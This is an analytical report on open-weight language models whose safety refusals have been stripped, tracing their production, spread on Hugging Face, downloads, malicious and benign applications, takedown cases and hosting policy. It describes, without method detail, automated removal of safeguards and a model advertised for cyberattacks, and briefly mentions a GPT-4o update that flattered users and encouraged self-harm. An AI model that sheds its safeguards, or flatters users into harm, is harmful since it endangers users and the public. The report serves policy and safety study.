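From January 2024 to October 2025, producers published about 89 original stripped models a month. A program that automated the removal of safeguards then became available, and over the next four and a half months the rate rose to about 338 a month. The number of producers grew from roughly 640 to 1,055.

Makers used the new program for 54% of originals in early 2026, or about 183 of the 338 a month. The other 155 or so were made by other methods or by methods 10a Labs couldn't identify. That is still well above the earlier 89 a month, so automation probably explains most of the rise but not all of it. Some of the 155 may also have been made with the program, since 21% of originals came with no indication of how their makers had stripped them.

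People who used the program were also more likely to publish again. Just 48.7% published only one model with it, compared with 69% to 75% of those who used fine-tuning. The program's users had less time to publish a second model, so the true difference may be larger.

The standing-number formula, u/(d − b), can be used to estimate how the faster rate could affect the number of stripped models present at any time. For originals alone, b is zero, so the formula multiplies the number of new originals a month by the average number of months each one lasts. The result depends on what "lasts" means, so the table uses three measures: the 43-day average for discussion on the Hub, an invented average of a year for use, and, for deletion, the rate of 0.04% a day that Rahman and colleagues observed.

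| What ends a model's presence | Average duration | Originals present at 89 a month | Originals present at 338 a month | Share of the rise complete after 4.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion stops | 1.4 months | 127 | 483 | 96% |
| People stop using it | 12 months | 1,068 | 4,056 | 31% |
| Its page disappears | 82 months | 7,300 | 27,700 | 5% |

In every row, the number eventually rises 3.8 times, in line with production. But the number of models under discussion would adjust within months, while the number online would keep growing for years. At the deletion rate used for models online, even the old production rate would eventually sustain more than twice the 3,471 originals in the survey. These durations come from the Hub as a whole and may differ for stripped models.

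The calculation also assumes production stays at 338 a month, which may not happen. When a new method appears, people can apply it to years of existing models, and one account worked through 72 families of base models in 79 days. Once that backlog is finished, production depends more on how often companies release new base models. If the rate returned to 89 a month, the standing number would eventually fall to its old level.

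Later counts don't show whether the rise continued. In May, the WYSU radio report *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) put the number of models stripped by one common method at more than 6,000, up from about 600 in 2024. In July, more than 6,500 models had one of three related tags, according to Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026). The two counts use different tags and both include copies, so the difference between them doesn't measure growth.

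Forecasts based on earlier trends would have been wrong. Sokhansanj saw growth in the production of safety-stripped models slowing in mid-2025 and attributed this to fewer notable base models. Within three months, production began to rise faster than ever.

Redistributors didn't fully keep up with the faster production of originals. In early 2026, people uploaded between 879 and 1,077 stripped models of all kinds a month. If at least 338 of these were originals each month, there were at most 2.2 other uploads per original, compared with nearly 2.6 over the whole survey. The newest originals had little time to be copied, and automation may also have produced many that nobody wanted to repackage.

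### Stripped models follow the popular base models

Producers of stripped models moved to new base models as other developers did. Chinese base models accounted for 1% of new stripped repositories in early 2024 and 55% by the second quarter of 2025. Their share has since been between 43% and 51%. Alibaba's Qwen makes up four fifths of the Chinese total.

Ordinary derivatives shifted in the same direction, as the rise of Qwen in Lambert and Brand's data shows. The comparison is only rough, because about two thirds of stripped repositories are compressed copies, while Lambert and Brand's data leave out conversions for home computers. Those conversions are especially common for small, popular models and would inflate the count.

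10a Labs attributes the shift to Qwen's wide use rather than to producers preferring Chinese models. The producer with the most copies builds 61% of its models on Chinese base models, while another prolific producer builds 83% of its models on Western ones.

Models that are popular with ordinary developers aren't necessarily as popular with producers of stripped models. In Sokhansanj's data, the share of stripped models based on Microsoft's Phi fell from 3.5% to 1.4% after March 2025, although Microsoft kept releasing new versions. Sokhansanj suggests that Phi's safeguards may be harder to remove, but he didn't test this, and people may just have preferred other models.

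This shift between base models is the best evidence in the surveys that safety-stripped models persist as a type, because new ones kept appearing as older bases became less popular.

### Share of the Hub

Stripped models are a very small share of the models on the Hub. 10a Labs had found 12,182 by early March 2026, about 0.46% of the 2.67 million models that Wu and colleagues counted on 28 February. Sokhansanj's total was at most 0.43% of the more than two million models on the Hub in September 2025. Under Lin and colleagues' broader definition, the share was about 0.6% in mid-2025.

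Safety-stripped models made up a higher share of new models. In January and February 2026, the Hub grew by about 4,100 models a day. People uploaded roughly 29 to 35 safety-stripped models a day, equal to 0.7% to 0.9% of that growth.

The share of stripped models is considerably larger among derivatives of Qwen, a popular model family, than across the Hub, where most models aren't chat models and so have no refusals to remove. About 12 of the stripped models uploaded each day in early 2026 were based on Qwen, if it still accounted for four fifths of the Chinese bases. Constellation Research, quoting Hugging Face, gives 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day, so around 6% of them may have been stripped models or copies of stripped models. This estimate combines two sources with different definitions, but it suggests that stripping is a much more common reason for modifying a leading language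 model than the Hub-wide share implies.

### Do people download them more than ordinary derivatives?

No one seems to have compared stripped models with matched ordinary derivatives, and the available numbers can't replace that comparison.

Sokhansanj found 43.1 million downloads for the 7,771 repositories with a download count, an average of about 5,500 each. Five accounts had 60.6% of those downloads, and twenty had 85.8%. The average doesn't show that stripped models are unusually popular, because a few heavily downloaded models can produce a high average even if nearly all the others have few downloads. theCUBE Research reports that 85.6% of all models on the Hub have fewer than 200 downloads, but Sokhansanj doesn't report how many stripped models do.

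His abstract mistakenly attributes the 60% to the top 5% of accounts (about 65) instead of the top five accounts. 10a Labs repeats the mistake and also applies the 60% to the number of models instead of their downloads.

The 43.1 million downloads of stripped models were less than 2% of all downloads on the Hub. Longpre and colleagues counted 2.2 billion downloads across the Hub after removing repeats, while Sokhansanj's figure of 43.1 million includes repeats. One ordinary model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million downloads at the time.

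It is also unclear whether people use the compressed copies much. Sokhansanj found that quantized versions were 47.5% of stripped repositories but had only 10.1% of their downloads, and concluded that they represent infrastructure more than actual use. For the Hub as a whole, Longpre and colleagues put quantized models at 4% of downloads. But the 10.1% is almost certainly too low, because the largest redistributor, which specialises in compressed copies, alone had 21.5% of all downloads. Sokhansanj counted a model as full precision if its description gave no sign of quantization, which probably put many compressed copies in the wrong group.

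Download counts also reflect a larger share of the use of stripped models than of ordinary ones. Many people use a popular ordinary model through an online service, which may download it once and serve thousands of customers. Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among 529 on OpenRouter in October 2025, so most people who want one have to download it. A stripped model could therefore have more downloads than an ordinary model with the same number of users.

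The evidence on abandonment is even weaker, because none of the surveys checked the same models again later to see which were still online or in use. 10a Labs reports "abandonment" rates, but these refer to producers who published only one model, and that model may still have many users.

Some large redistributors convert both stripped and ordinary models, so their uploads could allow a good comparison. A researcher could pair a stripped and an ordinary copy of the same base model, published by the same account in the same format and month, then track their downloads for a year. This would largely control for the account's fame, the file format and the models' age.

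### Applications built on stripped models

Applications are better evidence of use than downloads. 10a Labs searched GitHub, the main site for sharing program code, and found 1,643 applications that use an uncensored model, offer one by default or recommend one. General chatbots are the largest group, at 37%. Cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs make up 16% each, and the rest include role-play, storytelling and coding tools.

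The company classified 411 of them, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. It called the other 75% ambiguous because they could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. The classification had no category for harmless applications, so a document summariser whose author recommends an uncensored model would count as ambiguous.

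In a study by Lin and colleagues, two security specialists examined code and descriptions by hand and identified 229 GitHub applications that used uncensored models. Only 14 of these (6%) had a malicious purpose, even though the researchers counted erotic role-play and storytelling as malicious. The researchers described most of the others as benign programs for running a model at home.

Differences in the searches may explain much of the gap. Lin and colleagues searched for the names of models, while 10a Labs also searched for words that describe applications, which may have found more hacking tools. GPT-5 may also have taken boastful descriptions literally. The two surveys cover different periods, so malicious applications could also have become more common. Checking a sample of the 411 by hand would help to separate these explanations.

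A larger share of the commercial websites that Lin and colleagues examined had purposes they considered malicious. Of the 52 websites they confirmed ran on uncensored models, 43 offered erotic role-play or storytelling, hacking help or malicious code, including ten that offered hacking help or malicious code. The researchers started from directories of AI services and searched for uncensored ones, so these proportions don't apply to websites that use stripped models for other purposes without advertising it.

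Most of the GitHub applications seem to have few users. GitHub users give stars to projects they like, and the 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars in total, an average of seven each. The 109 applications built on one producer's models had 4,264 of those stars.

A single family of stripped models accounts for 499 applications, or 30%. 10a Labs attributes this mainly to convenience, since a popular program for running models at home includes the family in its built-in catalogue. The instructions for 43% of applications refer to that catalogue, while those for 14% refer to direct downloads from the Hub.

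The number of new applications built on stripped models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The increase began months before the removal of safeguards became automated, so a larger supply of stripped models can't have started it. 10a Labs links the increase to the growth of the catalogue, but it didn't count applications built on ordinary models, which may have multiplied just as fast.

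### Legitimate uses and the case for availability

People have many reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse. Security researchers need to write and study attack code to defend against it, and ordinary models may refuse to help. Samuel Hunter, a counterterrorism researcher, told WYSU that the police may use a modified model to simulate possible attacks. Safeguards also block some harmless questions by mistake, and some users complain about these refusals.

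Political censorship is another reason to remove a model's restrictions. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports that financial firms have hesitated to use models with Chinese origins, partly because inherited censorship could distort answers on topics such as risks in China's property sector. A firm that removes this censorship may not want to remove safeguards against weapons or fraud.

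Producers' descriptions of their models suggest that fiction and sexual content are more common purposes than hacking. Among the models that Lin and colleagues found, 3,446 were advertised for erotic role-play and 2,369 for adult storytelling, compared with 413 for offensive cybersecurity and 390 for medical advice or anatomy. A model can appear in several categories, and its description doesn't show how people use it.

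The developer of one program for removing safeguards told WYSU that AI models are tools for finding and processing information, much like search engines, and that a few companies shouldn't decide what everyone may ask. The developer also argued that if only powerful people had unrestricted models, existing power structures would become permanent.

*Guardrails Under Test* accepts much of the case for open weights, which let organisations keep their data private and let countries run capable models under their own laws. But it argues that a stripped model can do more than a search engine, because it can correct a user's mistakes, adapt instructions to the user's situation and encourage someone who is having doubts. Of the 27 models it tested, most with their safeguards intact, 15 gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond what a web search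 would provide.

There are a few reports of harmful use, but they don't show how common it is. WYSU describes a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an uncensored model to research explosives for an attack. Stripped models usually run on private computers, where nobody records the requests, so researchers can't directly count either harmful or legitimate uses.

Much of the disagreement is about how much public availability adds. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity researcher quoted by Stokel-Walker, acknowledges that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but says that offering the results to everyone is different. Automation has narrowed this difference for models that run on a home computer, since a user can now strip one in minutes. The difference remains larger for the biggest models, which require expensive equipment to modify. But most stripped models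 are small, and 41% of those in the 10a Labs survey have 3 to 8 billion parameters.

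## What happened when models were taken down

Anyone who objects to a stripped model can ask its host to remove it. Hosts and publishers have taken down several well-known models since 2022, and in some cases journalists or researchers later checked what was still available. Only two of the removals described here involved safety-stripped models, and the others are included for comparison. In every case, the outcome depended on who already had a copy and was willing to publish it again.

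### GPT-4chan

In June 2022, the YouTuber and AI researcher Yannic Kilcher published GPT-4chan, a language model fine-tuned on posts from a 4chan message board known for racist and antisemitic content. Its parent model, GPT-J, had only been trained to predict text and had no refusals to remove, so GPT-4chan wasn't a safety-stripped model. Kilcher also ran bots that used the model to write more than 30,000 posts on the board in a few days, according to The Gradient, an online magazine about AI.

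Hugging Face first decided to keep the model. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said it could stay if the model card and video warned about its problems and visitors couldn't try it out on its page. The company then rushed out a feature called gating, which limits who can download a model, and soon afterwards disabled access altogether. This all took about a week.

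By then, people had downloaded the model more than 1,000 times according to Fortune (2022), or more than 1,400 times according to The Gradient. Several of them posted it elsewhere and shared the links. How long those copies stayed online is unknown, but people could still have recreated the model without them, since Kilcher had trained a public model on a dataset that was already public.

### Stable Diffusion 1.5 and a leaked Mistral model

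The AI company Runway withdrew its image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from the Hub on 29 August 2024. Runway called this a planned retirement of research models, according to The Star's *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* (2024). The company had created the model with funding from Stability AI, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). Stanford researchers had identified it as the most popular model for generating explicit images. The model had only light filtering to begin with, so this is another comparison case.

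Users soon had replacements for the removed model. Longpre and colleagues list two repositories with the model's name among those created between August 2024 and August 2025. Judging by their names and dates, both are re-uploads. They had 2.4% and 1.1% of downloads of models created in that period, together more than the 2.8% for DeepSeek-R1, the most downloaded new model of the year.

These downloads can't have come from old programs still requesting the original page, because that page was gone. Someone had to redirect each program to a re-upload, although the developer of a popular program could do this for all its users at once. The figures can't show how much use the removal prevented, because the dataset leaves out the original page, so there is no earlier level of downloads to compare them with.

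Miqu, a large language model, is a different kind of comparison because there is no record of a takedown. Choksi and colleagues describe it as a leaked Mistral model that an individual posted without a licence or any limit on access. Although its publication was unauthorised, it was among the models with the most persistent discussion in their data, which run to December 2024.

### Image models of real people

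Civitai, a site for sharing image generators, announced in May 2025 that it would ban models designed to reproduce the likeness of real people. Users had made non-consensual pornography with such models, and payment processors had pressured the site. Civitai then deleted at least 50,000 of the models. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found more than 5,000 of them on the Hub.

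This is the most informative of the comparison cases because we know how many models were deleted. About one in ten of them was available on one other site, even after an organised effort to save them. Civitai had given its users notice, hundreds of them joined an archiving group, and some shared software that re-uploaded models in batches. The rest of the models may survive on private disks or on sites that 404 Media didn't check, but they were no longer as easy to find.

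The re-uploads had generic names, so a search of the Hub for a celebrity's name wouldn't have found them. 404 Media identified them with the help of Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, two University of Zurich researchers who had kept a list of the deleted models. Researchers who search by name could easily conclude that a ban had worked when people had only renamed the files.

### Two removals of stripped models

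The second-largest redistributor of stripped models disappeared from the Hugging Face Hub some time after early March 2026, when 10a Labs finished collecting data. Its account had published 936 compressed copies, about 11% of those in the survey. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* doesn't identify who removed them. Hugging Face may have taken them down, or the owner may have closed the account.

The paper claims that copies of these models persist elsewhere but gives no count. This is plausible for most of them, because the account only repackaged other people's models, and the originals remained when it disappeared. The loss was also small, since people were uploading about that many stripped models every month.

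The other removal came in early October 2026, when Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese language model, that its publisher had advertised for offensive cyber operations. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news article that draws on Stokel-Walker's reporting, says that in November the same publisher still had other models on the Hub that the publisher described as unrestricted or abliterated. One was another version of GLM-5.3, which supposedly refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Anthropic had found that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts.

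Neither report says whether anyone re-uploaded the removed version. Users had little need for a re-upload, because a close substitute was available from the same account.

These cases probably make removal look less effective than it is. More people want to preserve a famous model than an obscure one, and failed takedowns are more newsworthy than successful ones. If Hugging Face deleted an obscure model without safeguards, and none of the few people who had downloaded it posted it again, the removal would go unreported.

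### The chance that at least one copy survives

A calculation shows how much copying protects a model. If n copies are online and each is removed with probability q, independently of the others, then all of them disappear with probability q^n, and at least one survives with probability 1 − q^n.

The table gives this probability for a 50% chance of removing each copy and for a much more thorough effort. The last two rows assume that whole accounts disappear at once, rather than that each copy is removed independently.

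| Copies online | Chance of survival if q = 0.5 | Chance of survival if q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 3 | 88% | 27% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 65% |
| 10, spread over three accounts | 88% | 27% |
| 10, all in one account | 50% | 10% |

Ten independent copies of a model are very hard to eliminate, because a host would have to remove each one with a probability of about 99% to have a 90% chance of removing them all. But ten copies in a single account are no safer than one, and redistributors often publish the same model in several compressed versions. A model's survival therefore depends more on the number of accounts that hold it than on the number of files.

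Copies on the same site also share a risk. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the site bans this type of model and deletes every copy, as Civitai did. If q is otherwise 0.5 and the copies are independent, the probability that at least one of ten survives is 0.8 × 0.999, or about 80%. With a hundred copies, it is still about 80%. Adding one copy on another site, with an independent 50% chance of surviving, raises the probability to about 90%.

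A site can also block exact copies automatically. It computes a hash, a short fingerprint of a file's contents, and rejects every later upload with the same hash, whatever the file's name. Compressing a model into a different format changes the hash, so redistributors' compressed copies would escape this check, even if they were made only so that the model could run on a laptop.

### Does removing originals reduce supply?

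10a Labs claims that removing originals barely reduces supply, based mainly on an average of 2.4 copies per original. It also cites the account with 936 copies, but that account belonged to a redistributor, so its disappearance can't show what happens when originals are removed.

The average number of copies per model is also a poor predictor of how many models survive. If every model has three copies and q is 0.5, 88% of models survive. If one model in ten has 21 copies and the others have one each, the average is still three, but only 55% survive.

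The average number of copies per original allows a rough estimate of how many originals have none. If redistributors picked originals at random, about 10% would have no copies. If the number of copies followed a geometric distribution, which is more uneven, about 30% would have none. The real distribution is clearly uneven, so the higher figure is probably more accurate.

Removing every original would then leave perhaps 70% of stripped models available on the Hub in compressed form. The claim is therefore about right for the models that people want most, but probably wrong for a substantial minority. Many of the 30% that disappeared would be models nobody had bothered to repackage, so the loss to users would be proportionally smaller.

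Developers could lose more, because if only compressed copies remained, people could still run the stripped model but would find it harder to build on.

How quickly a host acts also matters. If it removes an original before anyone has copied it, there is only one copy to remove. GPT-4chan was downloaded more than a thousand times in the few days before its host acted. 10a Labs doesn't report how soon redistributors copy a new original, so it is unclear how quickly a host would have to act.

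### Random and targeted removal

Research on networks suggests that the choice of target matters as much as the number of removals. In 2000, Albert, Jeong and Barabási simulated losses in networks where a few nodes have most of the links. Deleting up to 5% of the nodes at random hardly changed the average distance between the others, but deleting the most connected 5% roughly doubled it.

Redistribution is also concentrated. Removing the three largest of the thousand or so redistributors would delete about 4,200 copies, or half of the total, while removing three at random would delete about 24 on average. For this reason, 10a Labs calls redistribution the narrowest point in the supply of stripped models.

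The comparison with networks is limited, though. Albert and colleagues measured how well the remaining nodes could reach each other, as computers on the internet must, whereas someone who wants a stripped model needs only one working copy. A compressed copy still works after every other copy is gone, but adapters need their parent model to run.

For complete models, the effect of targeting the three largest redistributors therefore depends on how much their collections overlap with those of other accounts. If other accounts had converted the same models, removing the three would halve the number of copies without making any model unavailable in compressed form. With no overlap, every model the three had converted would lose its compressed copies.

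Now that the 936 copies have disappeared, researchers with the original survey data could measure the overlap by checking how many of those models still have a compressed copy in another account, and how many still have an original. A second check several months later would show whether other redistributors had replaced the missing copies.

### What removing the largest redistributors would change

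Removing the largest redistributors would mainly inconvenience people who run models at home and rely on ready-made compressed files. These users would also lose the chance to discuss their requests with the redistributors, which they have done about 3,000 times with the largest account. Some people would give up, and others would compress the original models themselves.

The number of copies would recover within a year or so. In early 2026, people uploaded roughly 540 to 740 copies of stripped models a month. At that rate, replacing 4,200 copies would take six to eight months. If the three accounts had made half of these uploads and nobody took their place, it would take about twice as long. Most of the new copies would be of newer models, so some older ones might never return.

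Producers would keep publishing new models in any case. A single purge changes the number of models present but none of the three rates in the standing-number formula, u/(d − b), so the population grows back to its old level. Only continuing action has a lasting effect. For example, if producers kept publishing 338 originals a month and the Hub removed each one after an average of one month, about 338 would be online at any time, compared with the 3,471 counted in the survey. Anyone who wanted a particular model could still save it while it was online.

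Developers cannot remove private copies of a model. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. When testers found that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o made it flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. Casper and colleagues conclude that withdrawing a model can make it much less accessible, but that there is no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing existing copies.

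Removing models from the Hub wouldn't affect the separate catalogue that many applications rely on. The 10a Labs survey didn't cover several other model-sharing sites, so half of the copies it found is less than half of all copies.

Removing whole accounts would also delete many ordinary models. Closing the third-largest redistributor's account, for example, would remove about 70 ordinary models for every stripped one. Deleting only the stripped repositories would avoid this, but the host would have to identify them and keep checking for new ones.

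### Hugging Face's rules and new law

Hugging Face's content policy covers some stripped models, depending on their purpose. ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* quotes the policy's ban on content designed to damage systems or gain unauthorised access to them, and on content that attempts to generate malicious code. The policy also forbids sexual content made without consent and any sexual content involving minors. Before uploading a model, users must take steps to reduce the risk that people use it to generate child abuse or pro-terrorist material. The company can delete content, close accounts and judge new kinds of risk case by case.

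None of these clauses mentions the removal of safeguards. A model advertised for hacking clearly breaks the rules, but a general chat model that answers everything, including questions about hacking, may not. The October removal fits this reading, since Hugging Face deleted the version advertised for attacks and left similar models that the same publisher described only as unrestricted. If the company generally decides by how a model is advertised, a publisher can avoid removal by writing a blander description.

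GitHub has a comparable rule for AI tools that produce non-consensual sexual images or terrorist content. GitHub examines a project's configuration, marketing and documentation, the sites it links to and the support its maintainers offer. Looking beyond the description makes relabelling less effective, but it takes more work per project, and the Hub would have to do that work for thousands of stripped models.

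In *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), Hugging Face made consent a core value and promised to intervene in disputes between users and publishers only when necessary. Its enforcement seems to lag behind its written rules. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models on the Hub for making pornographic images of female celebrities, in violation of the policy.

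People who study these models disagree about how strict a host should be. 何 reports that Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, doubts that the benefits of stripped models outweigh their risks, since nobody controls a model after its release. Andrew Arditi, an AI researcher, favours a compromise that lets people study how to customise models without removing almost all of their safeguards.

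The written policy doesn't appear to have changed in 2026. ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' terms, captured a version in August that is dated 10 April 2025, and had recorded no change by 21 October. Stokel-Walker argues that Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face has made enforcing the policy more pressing.

*Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) describes a European Union ban on AI systems that are designed to create non-consensual intimate images or that lack reasonable safeguards against doing so. The European Parliament approved the ban on 16 June 2026, but in July it still needed formal adoption by the Council, which represents the member states. It was due to take effect on 2 December. The UK has also taken steps to ban apps that undress people in photographs, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*.

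The European ban could affect many of the image tools on the Hub. Bouchaud and Semenzin examined popular demonstration apps there in June and found that only 3% checked their output for prohibited images and none checked users' requests. They describe the ban as covering sexual images and child abuse material, so it would not apply to a language model whose refusals have been removed unless the model could also produce such material.
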